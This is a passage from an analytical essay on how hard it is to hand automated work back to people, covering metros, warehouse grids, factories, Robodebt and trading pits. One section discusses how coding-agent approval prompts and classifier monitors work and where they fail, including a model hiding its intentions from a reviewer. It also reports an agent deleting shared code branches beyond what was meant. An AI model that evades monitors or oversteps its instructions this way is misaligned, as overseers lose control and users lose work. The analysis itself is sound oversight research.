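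The Georgia Straight's *SkyTrain shutdown review from 20 years ago ignored, expert says* reports that a 1993 review recommended having attendants on board who could drive the trains during outages. By 2014, putting dedicated staff on the trains would have cost almost 20 million Canadian dollars a year.

### From Paris to Copenhagen

Other metros' arrangements fall between London's and Vancouver's. Railway Signalling Concepts' *Metro Rail Application of Special Procedure Driver less Train Operation* (2022) reproduces Indian rules under which an employee may travel on a driverless train, normally outside the cab, with no responsibility for operating it "except for failure recovery". The rules also allow trains to run with no employee aboard. Pascoe and Ghiggi's *Lessons Learned So Far* (2012) reports that Copenhagen's designers planned for trains with stewards but no drivers.

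Copenhagen also tries to avoid needing rescues. *Rolling stock, train systems and signalling*, by the metro's owner, Metroselskabet, explains that all important parts of the system are duplicated, so that a replacement takes over if one fails. This should deal with most single faults, but it helps less if both copies depend on something without a duplicate, as several of SkyTrain's communication systems depended on one circuit.

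Paris runs line 14, which opened in 1998, at grade 4 and has converted two much older lines, 1 and 4, to the same grade. During the conversion of line 1, trains with and without drivers shared the track. *L'opération d'automatisation de la ligne 1* (2012), a presentation by the regional transport authority Île-de-France Mobilités, found that the old system caused frequent short delays, while delays on the automatic system were very rare but generally long. Early faults included trains that stopped communicating and trains whose position the system had lost.

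That usually benefits passengers, but it makes failures harder to prepare for, because staff get little real practice and each incident may be large. STRMTG, the French state's transport safety service, notes that the operator of a driverless line can only estimate how many people it will have to evacuate, what resources it will need and how long the evacuation will take.

Conversion also involves much more than removing the driver's cab. Siemens, which supplies automatic metros, lists extra equipment to protect the track and platforms, where a driver would otherwise have watched for people. None of this equipment prevents a person from driving, and the mixed service on line 1 shows that an operator can introduce automation while some trains still have drivers. Going back would be harder. The National Transport Authority's *Benefits of Automation* (2022), written for Dublin's planned MetroLink,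 describes a service that would no longer have to fit around drivers' shifts and meal breaks. To put a driver back on every train, such a metro would have to recruit and train drivers and rebuild its timetable around their working hours, even if a driving desk on each train saved it from having to rebuild the trains.

### Why metros kept the controls

The physical difference between roads and railways probably explains most of the contrast with cars. Other drivers can often steer around a stopped robotaxi, and a tow truck can usually reach it. A stopped metro train blocks every train behind it, and it may be in a tunnel or, as at West India Quay, on a viaduct more than nine meters above the ground. A SkyTrain can carry up to 500 people, some of whom may decide to get out and walk along the track. Moving the train a few hundred meters to a platform lets passengers leave safely and makes the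 train easier for staff to reach.

Metro operators can also keep reserve controls safe more easily. They employ the people who use the controls, can train them on one or two kinds of train, and can lock the controls away from everyone else, so passengers are unlikely to press anything by mistake.

The long service life of trains may matter too. In 2014 SkyTrain still used control technology based on 30-year-old logic, and buyers of a train that will run for decades cannot foresee every way its software will fail. A joystick is an inexpensive safeguard against those failures. Public ownership is a weaker explanation, since private companies operate some of these systems. Serco, for example, ran the DLR under contract at the time of the derailment.

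Metro rules do not seem to penalize operators for keeping the controls, whereas US car rules can. The British rail principles accept an onboard console as one way to recover a failed train but do not require it. The operator may instead drive the train remotely, if the remote driver has a clear view of the track, or send another train to push or pull it. A manufacturer could therefore omit the console and still satisfy the principles. It is unclear whether any newer metro trains in passenger service lack a console.

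Remote driving is the most likely replacement for onboard controls, since it avoids the wait for someone to reach the train, but it requires contact between the train and the control center. On July 21, 2014, SkyTrain's control center lost contact with its trains, and only the attendants who had walked out along the track could still move them. *Who drives the driverless train?*, by the train manufacturer Alstom, is therefore wrong to assure passengers that an operator in the control center can always take over if a train malfunctions.

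## Spaces closed to people: robotic storage grids and lights-out factories

When SkyTrain's control center lost contact with its trains, attendants could walk along the track to reach them. Some automated buildings, such as robotic storage grids, have no room for people to walk, so workers cannot get to the goods even if every control still works.

### A warehouse without aisles

In a conventional warehouse, goods sit on racks along aisles wide enough for people or forklift trucks. AutoStore, a Norwegian company, and Ocado, a British online grocer that also sells warehouse technology, make storage grids without aisles. Bins sit directly on top of one another in tall stacks, which stand side by side in a metal frame, and robots drive over the top. *Robotic service device and handling method*, a patent document about such systems, explains that reaching containers from above removes the need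 for aisles and so fits more containers into a given space.

Ingenia's *Hives of activity* describes how one of Ocado's robots fetches an item. The robot drives along rails to the right stack, stops above it and lowers a grabbing mechanism to lift the top bin. If the item is further down, the robot puts that bin on another stack and goes back for the next one. It then carries the right bin to a pick station, where a person takes out the item and adds it to a customer's order. Ocado's engineers used simulation to set the maximum stack depth at 21 bins, taking into account the space available and the strength of the bins.

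Intel's *Accelerate Retail Order Fulfillment with Automated Storage and Retrieval from AutoStore*, a promotional document, says the grid can provide up to four times the storage capacity in the same building and up to five times the speed of manual picking. These are a vendor's upper limits, and a typical customer probably gains less. The extra capacity comes from filling the space where people would have stood, so an owner who wanted to put the aisles back would have to give up much of the storage that justified buying the grid.

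### When a robot or the software stops

People can still get to a robot that breaks down on top of the grid. The robots need only 60 centimeters of clearance, but AutoStore recommends at least two meters so that staff can cross the grid on service vehicles. In 2024 it announced a motorized version of the vehicle. This access is for repairing the machine, and someone on top of the six-meter-deep store can reach the top layer at best.

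A working robot can reach a buried bin by lifting out the ones above it, but this would be hard for a person to do by hand. AutoStore's bins hold up to 30 kilograms each, and in the version Intel describes they are stacked up to 24 high. To reach the bottom bin in a stack of that height, a person would first have to lift out 23 others, holding up to 690 kilograms in total. The gaps between stacks are only centimeters wide, so a person couldn't climb down beside them.

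The worker would also have to know which stack to dig in. The bins look alike because they are standardized, and the robots keep rearranging them while retrieving and returning stock. If the central controller that coordinates the robots fails and the record of bin locations is lost with it, staff can't look up where a bin is or use the robots to lift it out. A list printed just before the failure would give them the locations, but they would still need a way to lift the bins.

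AutoStore describes its pick stations, which it calls ports, as the place where workers get access to the inventory. If the software failed, a worker at a port could finish with the bin already there but would then have to wait. A crew with a winch and enough days could presumably empty a grid by hand, but no supermarket could fill the day's orders that way. An owner therefore has to rely on a quick repair or on stock held elsewhere.

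### The fires at Andover and Erith

Two fires at Ocado warehouses showed what people can do inside a grid when they urgently need to reach its middle. The Andover warehouse, in southern England, contained two grids, each about 120 meters long, 80 meters wide and 6 meters high. According to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019), the design did not allow for people to enter the grids.

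At 1:41 a.m. on February 5, 2019, an electrical fault set fire to the plastic lid of a charging robot at Ocado's warehouse in Andover, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. The detection system, which samples the air for smoke, missed the fire, and an engineer noticed it at 2:15. Staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly in that time. Staff called the fire service about an hour after the fire started.

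By then the fire was deep in the stacks, where crews could not reach it. They tried hoses, compressed-air foam and an ultra-high-pressure lance without success. Several hundred firefighters and support staff worked at the site over four days, but the building was a total loss. Police and fire services also evacuated nearby homes because a three-tonne cylinder of ammonia was at risk of catching fire, according to Sharecast News' *Ocado says fire at distribution center puts 400 jobs at risk*. Ocado expected rebuilding to take at least two years. BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* put the cost at £100 million and reported that the company planned to cut 400 jobs.

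It is hard to say how much the missing aisles contributed to this loss. The fire authority's first report named the late call and the interruption to the sprinklers as contributory factors. Its second, *Presentation* (2019), concluded that firefighters could not have saved the building given those factors. The fire service was reviewing its own performance, so it had some incentive to reach that conclusion. Still, the first report contrasts the grid with ordinary warehouses, where aisles separate the racks. Aisles would probably have slowed the fire and let crews bring a hose closer to it.

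The fire at Erith, in southeast London, did much less damage. It started on July 16, 2021, when three robots collided on the grid. The sprinklers worked, about 800 staff left the building before firefighters arrived, and nobody was hurt. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) put the damage at less than 1 percent of the grid and credited fire measures the company had introduced, many of them after a 2019 safety review.

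The Erith fire shows that a fire in a grid need not destroy the building, at least if it's caught early and nobody interferes with the sprinklers. But London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records that even this small fire was not under control until more than 13 hours after the call. The brigade sent 15 engines and about 100 firefighters, and described the fire as "very deep seated".

Bateman (2021) reported in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* that some customers lost their orders. Ocado fell back on the grids at its other warehouses, moving some orders there, and within two days staff were sending out deliveries from a depot at Erith. The robots were working on the grid again within ten days. Ocado's statement does not mention anyone picking groceries from the grid by hand in the meantime.

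### How empty is a lights-out factory?

About 800 people worked in the automated building at Erith that day, and Andover had employed 850. Much of the work in such places is still manual, including picking at the stations and maintaining the robots. The same may be true of plants that manufacturers advertise as lights-out factories, meaning they run for long periods with no people on the production floor.

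The usual example of a lights-out factory is FANUC, a Japanese company whose robots build other robots. Press accounts have repeated for years that its lines can run unattended for up to 30 days. Even if that is right, the lines still depend on people returning at least once a month. Xiaomi's smartphone plant in Beijing, which opened in 2024, is better known today. The company has promoted it as running around the clock without production workers.

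Both companies benefit from making their factories sound impressive, and their descriptions imply more automation than they establish. A plant with a dark production floor may still need technicians to repair the machines, engineers to set them up for a new model, and people to bring in parts and deal with rejects. A fair test of the claim would count everyone the plant needs over a year, including contractors, not only those on the floor on a given night.

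Whether people can take the work back, however, depends less on headcount than on layout and product. If a factory has kept floor space beside its machines, its owner can turn on the lights and put people there, but if the machines stand too close together for anyone to work between them, the factory has the same problem as a storage grid. The product may also be an obstacle. Many components on a phone's circuit board are too small for people to place by hand at a useful speed, so a phone maker that switched off its placement machines would stop making phones, however many workers it hired.

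The remaining manual jobs are also shrinking. In July 2026, Ocado Group (2026) announced a warehouse for a European retailer where robots will pick items on the grid itself, which people do at stations in older sites. It should open in the company's 2028 financial year. Ocado's technology is also spreading. *Ocado and Lotte launch automated fulfilment centre in South Korea* (Peachey, 2026) reported the country's first such site that August.

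### Tesla builds a second line

Tesla's production of the Model 3 is among the best-documented cases of a manufacturer giving work back to people. The company had planned to automate production to an unusual degree and was struggling to make enough cars. On April 13, 2018, chief executive Elon Musk wrote that excessive automation had been a mistake and that "humans are underrated". BloombergQuint's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3* reports that he blamed, among other things, a complex network of conveyor belts that did not work.

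The retreat was narrower than Musk's remark suggests. In its first-quarter letter to shareholders, Tesla (2018) listed where it had introduced manual or semi-automated work: parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moves materials around the factory, and two steps of general assembly, in which workers and robots add components to a painted body. Tesla called the change temporary and still intended to automate the work fully in time. It expected the extra labor to reduce its profit margin on the car in the medium term.

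General assembly became the next bottleneck. Tesla had designed the main line, GA3, around hundreds of robotic lifters that brought parts to the cars. In its second-quarter letter, Tesla (2018) explained that the lifters were out of action relatively often and that the density of the line made the problem harder to deal with. Storage grids have a similar problem, because tightly packed equipment leaves little margin for failures.

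Tesla kept working on GA3 but also built another line, GA4, with a layout and processes similar to those it used for its older Model S and Model X. The company reported roughly equal quality and production cost on the two lines. Model 3 output rose from 2,270 in a good week in April to about 5,000 in the last week of June. GA4 does not account for all of the increase, because Tesla improved other parts of the process in the same months. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk's New Model 3 Target*, also reported a plan to run the factory around the clock.

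Several things made this possible. Tesla already had a less automated line and people who knew how to run it. The highly automated line was new, so those skills had not had years to fade. People could also assemble a Model 3. Tesla said it built GA4 quickly because the car's design was simple, although it had simplified the design partly to make automation easier. General assembly took fewer than 50 steps, about 70 percent fewer than on a conventional line. A product that is easy for robots to assemble may also be easy for people, which could make automation easier to reverse, at least in assembly work.

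Stamping, body welding, painting, and most battery and powertrain work at Tesla stayed highly automated. General assembly accounted for only about 3 percent of the Model 3's cost, excluding components, so Tesla could afford to do it less efficiently if it had to. The company did not try to run the paint shop by hand, and its letters contain no evidence that it could have. Its experience with general assembly therefore does not show that it could have run the whole factory by hand.

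### Kroger goes back to its stores

Kroger, the largest US grocery chain, reversed course on a bigger scale. In 2018 it agreed with Ocado to build robotic warehouses for online orders. *Kroger closing automated fulfillment centers as it tries to make delivery faster*, an Associated Press story republished by AM 920 The Answer, reports that the companies planned 20 sites but built only eight. On November 18, 2025, Kroger (2025) announced that it would close three of them, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida, and rely more on its stores and on delivery companies such as Instacart.

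Kroger had doubted the project for some time. Grocery Dive reports that it paused new construction in 2023 to see whether the open sites would meet its targets, and later closed three smaller depots that had not. Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive, told the publication that the warehouses were too far from customers and received too few orders to pay for the technology. American shoppers also cared more about fast delivery than Kroger had expected. These problems don't show that the robots worked badly, and with enough orders nearby they might have paid for themselves. Kroger kept the other five sites while it monitored their performance.

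The closures were expensive. Kroger expected to record about $2.6 billion in charges on the network and later reported $2.497 billion (Kroger, 2026). Most of this was presumably a write-down of money already spent on buildings and machines that have little value in any other use, rather than the cost of getting people to pick groceries again. Kroger also agreed to pay Ocado $350 million, partly for dropping a planned site in Charlotte, North Carolina, according to Ocado Group's *Update on Kroger Partnership* (2025).

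Returning the work to people was comparatively easy, because Kroger already had more than 2,700 stores with stock, staff and aisles, and it could deliver from 97 percent of them in less than two hours. Grocery Dive reported in June that Kroger's online business had made its first profit by the first quarter of 2026, and Digital Commerce 360 reported another profitable quarter after that. The closures probably helped, but Kroger counts advertising income in its online results, so the profit doesn't prove that picking in stores is cheaper than picking with robots.

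Kroger served Florida from a 340,000-square-foot automated warehouse in Groveland and several smaller depots. Fox 35 Orlando's *Is Kroger Delivery ending in Orlando?* noted that the company had no physical grocery stores in the state. When Kroger decided to close the warehouse, it therefore could not pass the orders to workers in nearby stores. It ended its Florida delivery service, as WUSF's *Kroger ending delivery service in Florida as it closes fulfillment centers* (2025) reported. According to the city of Groveland, the warehouse had about 1,400 jobs.

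Kroger could presumably have stayed in Florida by opening stores or a conventional warehouse, where people could have done the work. But it would have had to build that second system first, and it evidently did not think that worthwhile. Florida customers could buy food elsewhere. The gap between closing an automated system and opening one that people can operate would matter far more if the company were the only supplier of something essential.

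Tesla built a different line and Kroger used different buildings instead of making their automated spaces fit for people. Both could do this because an older way of working was still in everyday use. Neither company had to pay to keep it as a backup, because Tesla was selling cars from its older line and Kroger needed aisles for its customers.

Both companies also wanted to change course because their automation had disappointing results. A company with fast, cheap and profitable robots would have much less reason to keep the older line or the shops open, and might have closed them years before it needed them. Ocado has no supermarkets of its own to fall back on. It could send Erith's orders to its other warehouses because the fire affected only one building, but it could not do so if a software fault stopped all of them at once.

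## Human approval steps removed from business and software processes

When a company stops requiring a clerk to approve each payment, it removes a human-operable interface, even if the clerk's desk, screen and password remain. This change looks much easier to reverse than installing a storage grid, but work that no longer waits for people can grow until there are too few of them to check it. Restoring the approval step then means hiring many more people or slowing everything down.

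### What counts as a human checkpoint

A human checkpoint is a step where a process waits for a person who has the information, authority and time to change or refuse the outcome. If the person lacks any of these, the step is only a formal sign-off. Suppose a manager has to approve 300 invoices in an hour. The payment software waits for every click, but 12 seconds per invoice is too little time for the manager to find out whether the goods arrived. The approval log will still show a name and a time beside every payment, just as it would if the manager had reviewed each one carefully.

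The number of refusals is a better clue than the log to whether a manager reads the invoices, but it is ambiguous. A manager who never refuses one may be clicking without reading, or may have honest suppliers. Submitting some bad invoices as a test and counting how many the manager catches would help show which.

Whether a process waits for human approval determines what happens when nobody is there. Payments stop if the reviewer at a checkpoint goes home, but they all go out if a supervisor who can only watch and interrupt them leaves.

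### How the steps disappear

Organizations often remove approval steps gradually. For example, an insurer whose clerks read every claim might first let software pay claims below $500, because a clerk's time costs more than the occasional mistake. It might then adopt exception-only review, in which clerks see only the claims that the software flags as unusual. Finally, it might buy a system that takes a claim from the customer's phone app and sends payment straight to the bank, with no queue where the claim could wait and no screen where a clerk could open it. Before that purchase, the insurer could return to full review by changing a setting and finding enough clerks. Afterwards, it would also have to build review software.

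Software teams have made a similar change within a few years. Many now use coding agents, AI systems that write code and run commands on a computer. By default, OpenAI's agent Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, and must ask before acting outside it. Like the insurer's $500 limit, the sandbox boundary determines which actions need human approval. Users can also set approvals to "never", and OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that "there is nothing to review" in that case.

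Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode with no interface for asking a person anything. If an automated safety check keeps blocking the agent in this mode, the software ends the session, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This works as an emergency stop, but nobody can review the blocked command and allow it.

Software teams traditionally have a colleague read new code before it is used. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, warn that AI systems will soon write more code than people can review thoroughly, and recommend automated review as one safeguard. Other teams keep the final human check and drop the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a team at Adobe whose agents build and verify pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers then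 review the finished changes. Reviewing the whole result once may well work better than approving many small steps, but it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting something along the way.

### Robodebt

In 2015 and 2016, Australia's government removed a human check nationwide through a welfare scheme that the media named Robodebt. The government used the scheme to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while receiving benefits, and to demand that they repay the excess benefits.

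*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the manual process the Department of Human Services had used for years. The department compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. This produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and compliance officers investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk.

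An officer would ask the person for payslips. If those didn't settle the matter, the officer would use legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, enter the earnings for each fortnight into a calculator, and work out whether the person owed anything. Under the guidelines, the officer could spread a year's income evenly across the fortnights only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures.

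Averaging was a last resort because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and truthfully declared no income while on benefits for the other 13 fortnights. If the employer's report covered the whole year, averaging would put the person's income at A$1,000 in every fortnight, and the person would seem to have hidden A$13,000.

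The department weakened the human check before automating it. From July 2015, officers handled 100,000 cases under an interim procedure in which they no longer wrote to employers. If a person gave no reply or an incomplete one, the officer averaged the tax data and calculated a debt. People who phoned still had something like a checkpoint, because they reached an officer who was, in the Ombudsman's words, "capable of listening to explanations, making judgements". For people who never answered, the officer's calculation was a formality, because the officer could no longer find out what they had earned.

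The online system followed in July 2016 and was fully automated by September. It sent people letters asking them to confirm their income on a website. At first, the letters did not include a phone number for the compliance team. If someone did not respond, the system averaged their income and sent a debt notice. Some people had left the benefits system years earlier and never received the letter.

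Like the insurer, the system used built-in tolerances to determine which information to accept automatically, and officers reviewed the entries it marked as an "error". But the system treated averaging as a normal step, so reviewing only the exceptions was never likely to catch this, the scheme's main fault.

Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, who worked for the Ombudsman, report in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that the system generated about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases officers had previously investigated in a year. The department planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17. They call the decision to do without verified fortnightly data "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system", because officers no longer had to obtain it. A royal commission later listed the removal of officers as critical to the predicted savings, in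 a passage that Self-Employed Australia reprints.

Some staff who still dealt with the public lacked the authority to stop automated calls. barnoldlaw (2022), a legal blog, reprints evidence to a Senate inquiry about a woman who kept getting automated calls about a debt. Staff first suggested the calls were a scam. They then said the computer was making the calls, which "can't be overridden", and offered to reduce her repayments.

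An outside check also failed. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information available to the department when it raised them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that a senior public servant had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, although there was too little admissible evidence to establish a crime. The scheme continued until shortly after September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

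By then, the government had claimed A$1.76 billion in debts from about 526,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme.

The government cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and promised refunds. According to the royal commission's accounts, quoted in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the scheme cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, and saved an estimated A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million. A first class-action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second, which provides another A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. In *New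 robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia says it expects individually assessed payments to begin in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the Solicitor-General's advice.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission's view that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm. But officers following the interim procedure could produce the same wrong debts by hand, because the fault was in the averaging rule. The old procedure had protected people because officers looked for the real payslips and because the cost of their time limited the department to 20,000 cases a year. Having officers apply the new rule would have limited the number of cases again, but it would not have brought back the search for payslips.

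### Fifty reviewers or five hundred

If each case took as long as before, the department would have needed about 39 times as many officers to do all 783,000 planned reviews the old way. Such growth makes a human checkpoint hard to restore.

Suppose an organization makes 12,000 decisions a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. Review takes 400 hours a day, or 50 people working eight hours each. The organization then drops the review, so decisions no longer take up anyone's time, and over a few years the volume grows tenfold to 120,000 a day. Restoring the same review would take 4,000 hours a day, or 500 people. If the organization could find only the original 50, it would have to cut the volume by 90 percent.

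The organization might try to keep both the volume of decisions and the 50 reviewers. Reviewers would then have 12 seconds for each decision, as the manager had for each invoice, and their sign-off would be a formality rather than an effective check.

A better compromise is to give a tenth of the decisions the full two minutes. If software picks the tenth that look doubtful, reviewers may stop many individual mistakes but will miss any that the software doesn't flag. Reviewing a random tenth would let nine out of ten mistakes through, but it would quickly reveal a fault that affects a large share of cases. Random checks might have exposed Robodebt's averaging within weeks if the reviewers could get payroll records and managers listened to them.

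The calculation favors the organization by allowing no breaks and assuming that the first 50 reviewers still work there and remember how to do the job. It also assumes that volume grows because review was removed. Demand might have grown anyway, and the organization would then have needed more reviewers even if it had kept checking.

### AI agents and their permission requests

Coding agents create the same problem for individual users. An agent may ask permission to run commands dozens or hundreds of times in a project. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The gap suggests that people do refuse when the question is large enough to be worth reading. However, users often reject a plan just because they want something different, so the 39 percent does not measure how often they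 avoided danger.

Users also let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share passed 40 percent by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 percent to about 9 percent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by monitoring it rather than approving each action.

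This is plausible, and for code that can be tested and undone it may be a good trade. But monitoring doesn't replace a checkpoint, because the agent carries on even when the user isn't watching. Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks. In a separate sample of individual agent actions, Anthropic's software detected some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones, though it tended to overestimate that involvement.

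AI companies are replacing the user's approval with a second model, often called a classifier, that judges each risky action before it happens. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for approval. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans in August 2026. Cursor has made a similar reviewer the default for new users of its coding software. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7 percent of chats using this reviewer interrupt the user at least once.

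OpenAI introduced its version of automated review in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 agent actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to proceed in four cases and asked the user in three. Under manual approval, the agent would have interrupted the user 720 times.

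Anthropic's log of its agents' mistakes includes the kind of loss these checks are meant to prevent. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent deleted branches on the shared server that matched a pattern. It had misread the instruction, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic does not say how much work was lost or whether anyone had approved the command, so it is unclear whether a permission request would have saved the branches.

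### The case for removing approvals

The best argument for dropping permission requests is that people stop reading them. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. A classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

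The testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. A human check that adds so little is hard to defend if it interrupts people throughout the day.

Anthropic sells the product and had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose, and a developer working on a live database would probably be more careful. But the decline over a session looks like fatigue, which affects developers too.

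Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own settings and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

The second argument for removing approval steps is that they cause delay. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. In Australia, officers had no time to review about 280,000 of the 300,000 discrepancies each year, and some of those were presumably real overpayments. It was reasonable for the government to want a faster process, though the one it chose was unlawful.

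Human review can also add errors. One woman who complained to the Ombudsman had received a Robodebt notice for A$4,386.09. A compliance officer wrongly marked her reassessment as complete on screen, which triggered a letter saying that she owed nothing. A Centrelink office then told her that the letter was wrong. In January 2017, after she had sent in payslips and other evidence, another manual reassessment cut the debt by almost 90 percent, to A$507.55.

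Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. A classifier adds protection for those users, but Anthropic acknowledged in its March account that replacing manual approval with the classifier is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

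The evidence therefore supports removing small, frequent approval requests more than removing people from the process. Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, and its own experiment suggests that under such rules people would mostly approve actions without much scrutiny, which matters for oversight laws such as the EU AI Act. Requiring approval at only a few points, such as before an agent deletes shared data or sends money, would tire users less, and they might give those requests the attention they already give to plans.

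A classifier is also a poor substitute for a human reviewer if the AI may have aims of its own. Trębacz and colleagues caution that OpenAI's reviewer is not a defense against a model that strategically hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. A tired user would probably approve that request too, though a rested user with time to investigate might not. Agents now make so many requests that it is hard to find enough people to review them that carefully.

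For now, the approval screen is still there, and a Claude Code user can return to manual approval with a keystroke, but keeping up with the requests would be hard. In OpenAI's example, the user would go from answering three requests to 720. At two minutes each, review would take 24 hours instead of six minutes.

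## Trading pits: a human system that needed a crowd

Most futures exchanges once depended on crowds of traders shouting prices at one another, and nearly all of those crowds are gone. (Futures are contracts to buy or sell something, such as corn or a government bond, at an agreed price on a later date.) Restoring an approval step may take hundreds of reviewers who can each work alone, but traders on an exchange floor need other people to buy from and sell to. An exchange that wanted to bring back floor trading could fit out a room fairly quickly, but it would also have to persuade enough traders to come at the same time.

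### How a pit worked

Traders call this method open outcry. In Chicago, the pit was typically an octagon of steps leading down to a small central floor, so that everyone could see everyone else. Brokers stood there to carry out customers' orders, alongside "locals", who traded with their own money. A typical trade went like this:

1. A customer telephoned an order to a desk at the edge of the floor, and a clerk passed it to a broker in the pit on paper or by hand signal.
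2. The broker shouted a price and a quantity and signaled them by hand. A palm facing inward meant buying, and a palm facing outward meant selling.
3. Anyone else trading in the pit could accept all or part of the offer by shouting back and catching the broker's eye.
4. Both traders wrote down the price, the quantity and each other's identity, and an exchange employee beside the pit reported the price to the outside world.
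5. Clerks sent both records to the clearing house, which checked that they matched. If they didn't, the two sides had to sort out the difference, usually before the next day's trading.
6. The clearing house then became the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer, so neither had to worry about whether the other would pay.

This worked well only when the pit was busy. Suppose a broker has to sell 200 corn contracts, and each local will take five at close to the current price. Forty locals can absorb the whole order at once. If only four turn up, the broker sells 20 contracts and must then cut the price or wait. The four may also pay less for those 20, since each of them could have trouble reselling them. Customers who get poor prices send their orders elsewhere, so the locals have less business and some of them leave too.

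An empty pit can therefore be useless even when its human-operable interface is complete. A trader might have a place to stand, a working price board, a door pass and the exchange membership that open outcry requires, but nobody to trade with. An exchange can't keep a crowd of traders in reserve the way a metro operator can keep a driving desk under a locked cover for years. Cash has a similar weakness, since banknotes are useful only while enough shops accept them.

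### How the pits emptied

Traders could leave a pit quickly, as they did at LIFFE, London's main futures exchange. In 1997 its pit still handled most trading in futures on German government bonds, but by the end of 1998 a rival exchange in Frankfurt, which offered the same product on screens, had almost all of the business. LIFFE moved its other products to screens and closed its last pits in 2000. The pits still worked as equipment, but the orders had moved and the traders had to follow them.

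Chicago's pits declined more slowly. In February 2015, CME Group (2015), which owns the city's main futures exchanges, announced that it would close most of its futures pits in Chicago and New York because they handled only 1 percent of its futures volume. The pits closed that July. South China Morning Post's *Chicago futures pits closing bell rings for last time* describes veteran traders returning to the grain floor to see the end of 167 years of open-outcry futures trading in the city. The last person to leave the corn pit had been a corn broker for more than 35 years.

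Options pits stayed open. An option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to trade at a set price. Traders often combine several options into one deal, which is harder to arrange on a screen. CME also kept one futures pit, for the S&P 500 stock index, because traders in the neighboring options pit used those futures. This suggests that a pit may depend on other pits as well as on its own crowd.

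The New York options pits did not last long without the futures traders. By April 2016, their volume had fallen by 53 percent in little more than a year, to 7,500 contracts a day. On one day that month, according to Fortune (2016), just over 3,000 crude oil options traded on the floor and more than 200,000 on CME's electronic system, so the floor had about 1.5 percent of the trade. CME decided to close the floor at the end of the year.

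In March 2020, CME shut its remaining pits because of COVID-19. According to BNN Bloomberg, people still traded about a dozen of its roughly 2,100 products by voice, and only one, options on eurodollar futures (a bet on US interest rates), had enough floor business to justify reopening. That pit reopened in August 2020, along with trading in similar options on SOFR, the interest rate replacing the old benchmark. In May 2021, CME Group (2021) announced that the other closed pits would not reopen.

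Grain brokers objected to the closures. Star Tribune's *Death of Chicago's grain options pits hits traders as crop prices soar* (2021) reports that brokers missed the pits in volatile markets, and that even traders who worked away from the floor had found complicated options deals easier with its help. But there weren't enough of these deals to bring the pits back. A pit with plenty of business reopened after the five-month interruption, while those with little stayed closed. Most of those would probably have closed within a few years anyway, so the pandemic may only have made it happen sooner.

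CME later sold its old 60,000-square-foot floor to an electricity company that wanted the space for a substation. In 2022, CME moved the surviving pit to a room less than a tenth of the size. A market maker there was pleased because he could hear better.

### The New York Stock Exchange without its floor

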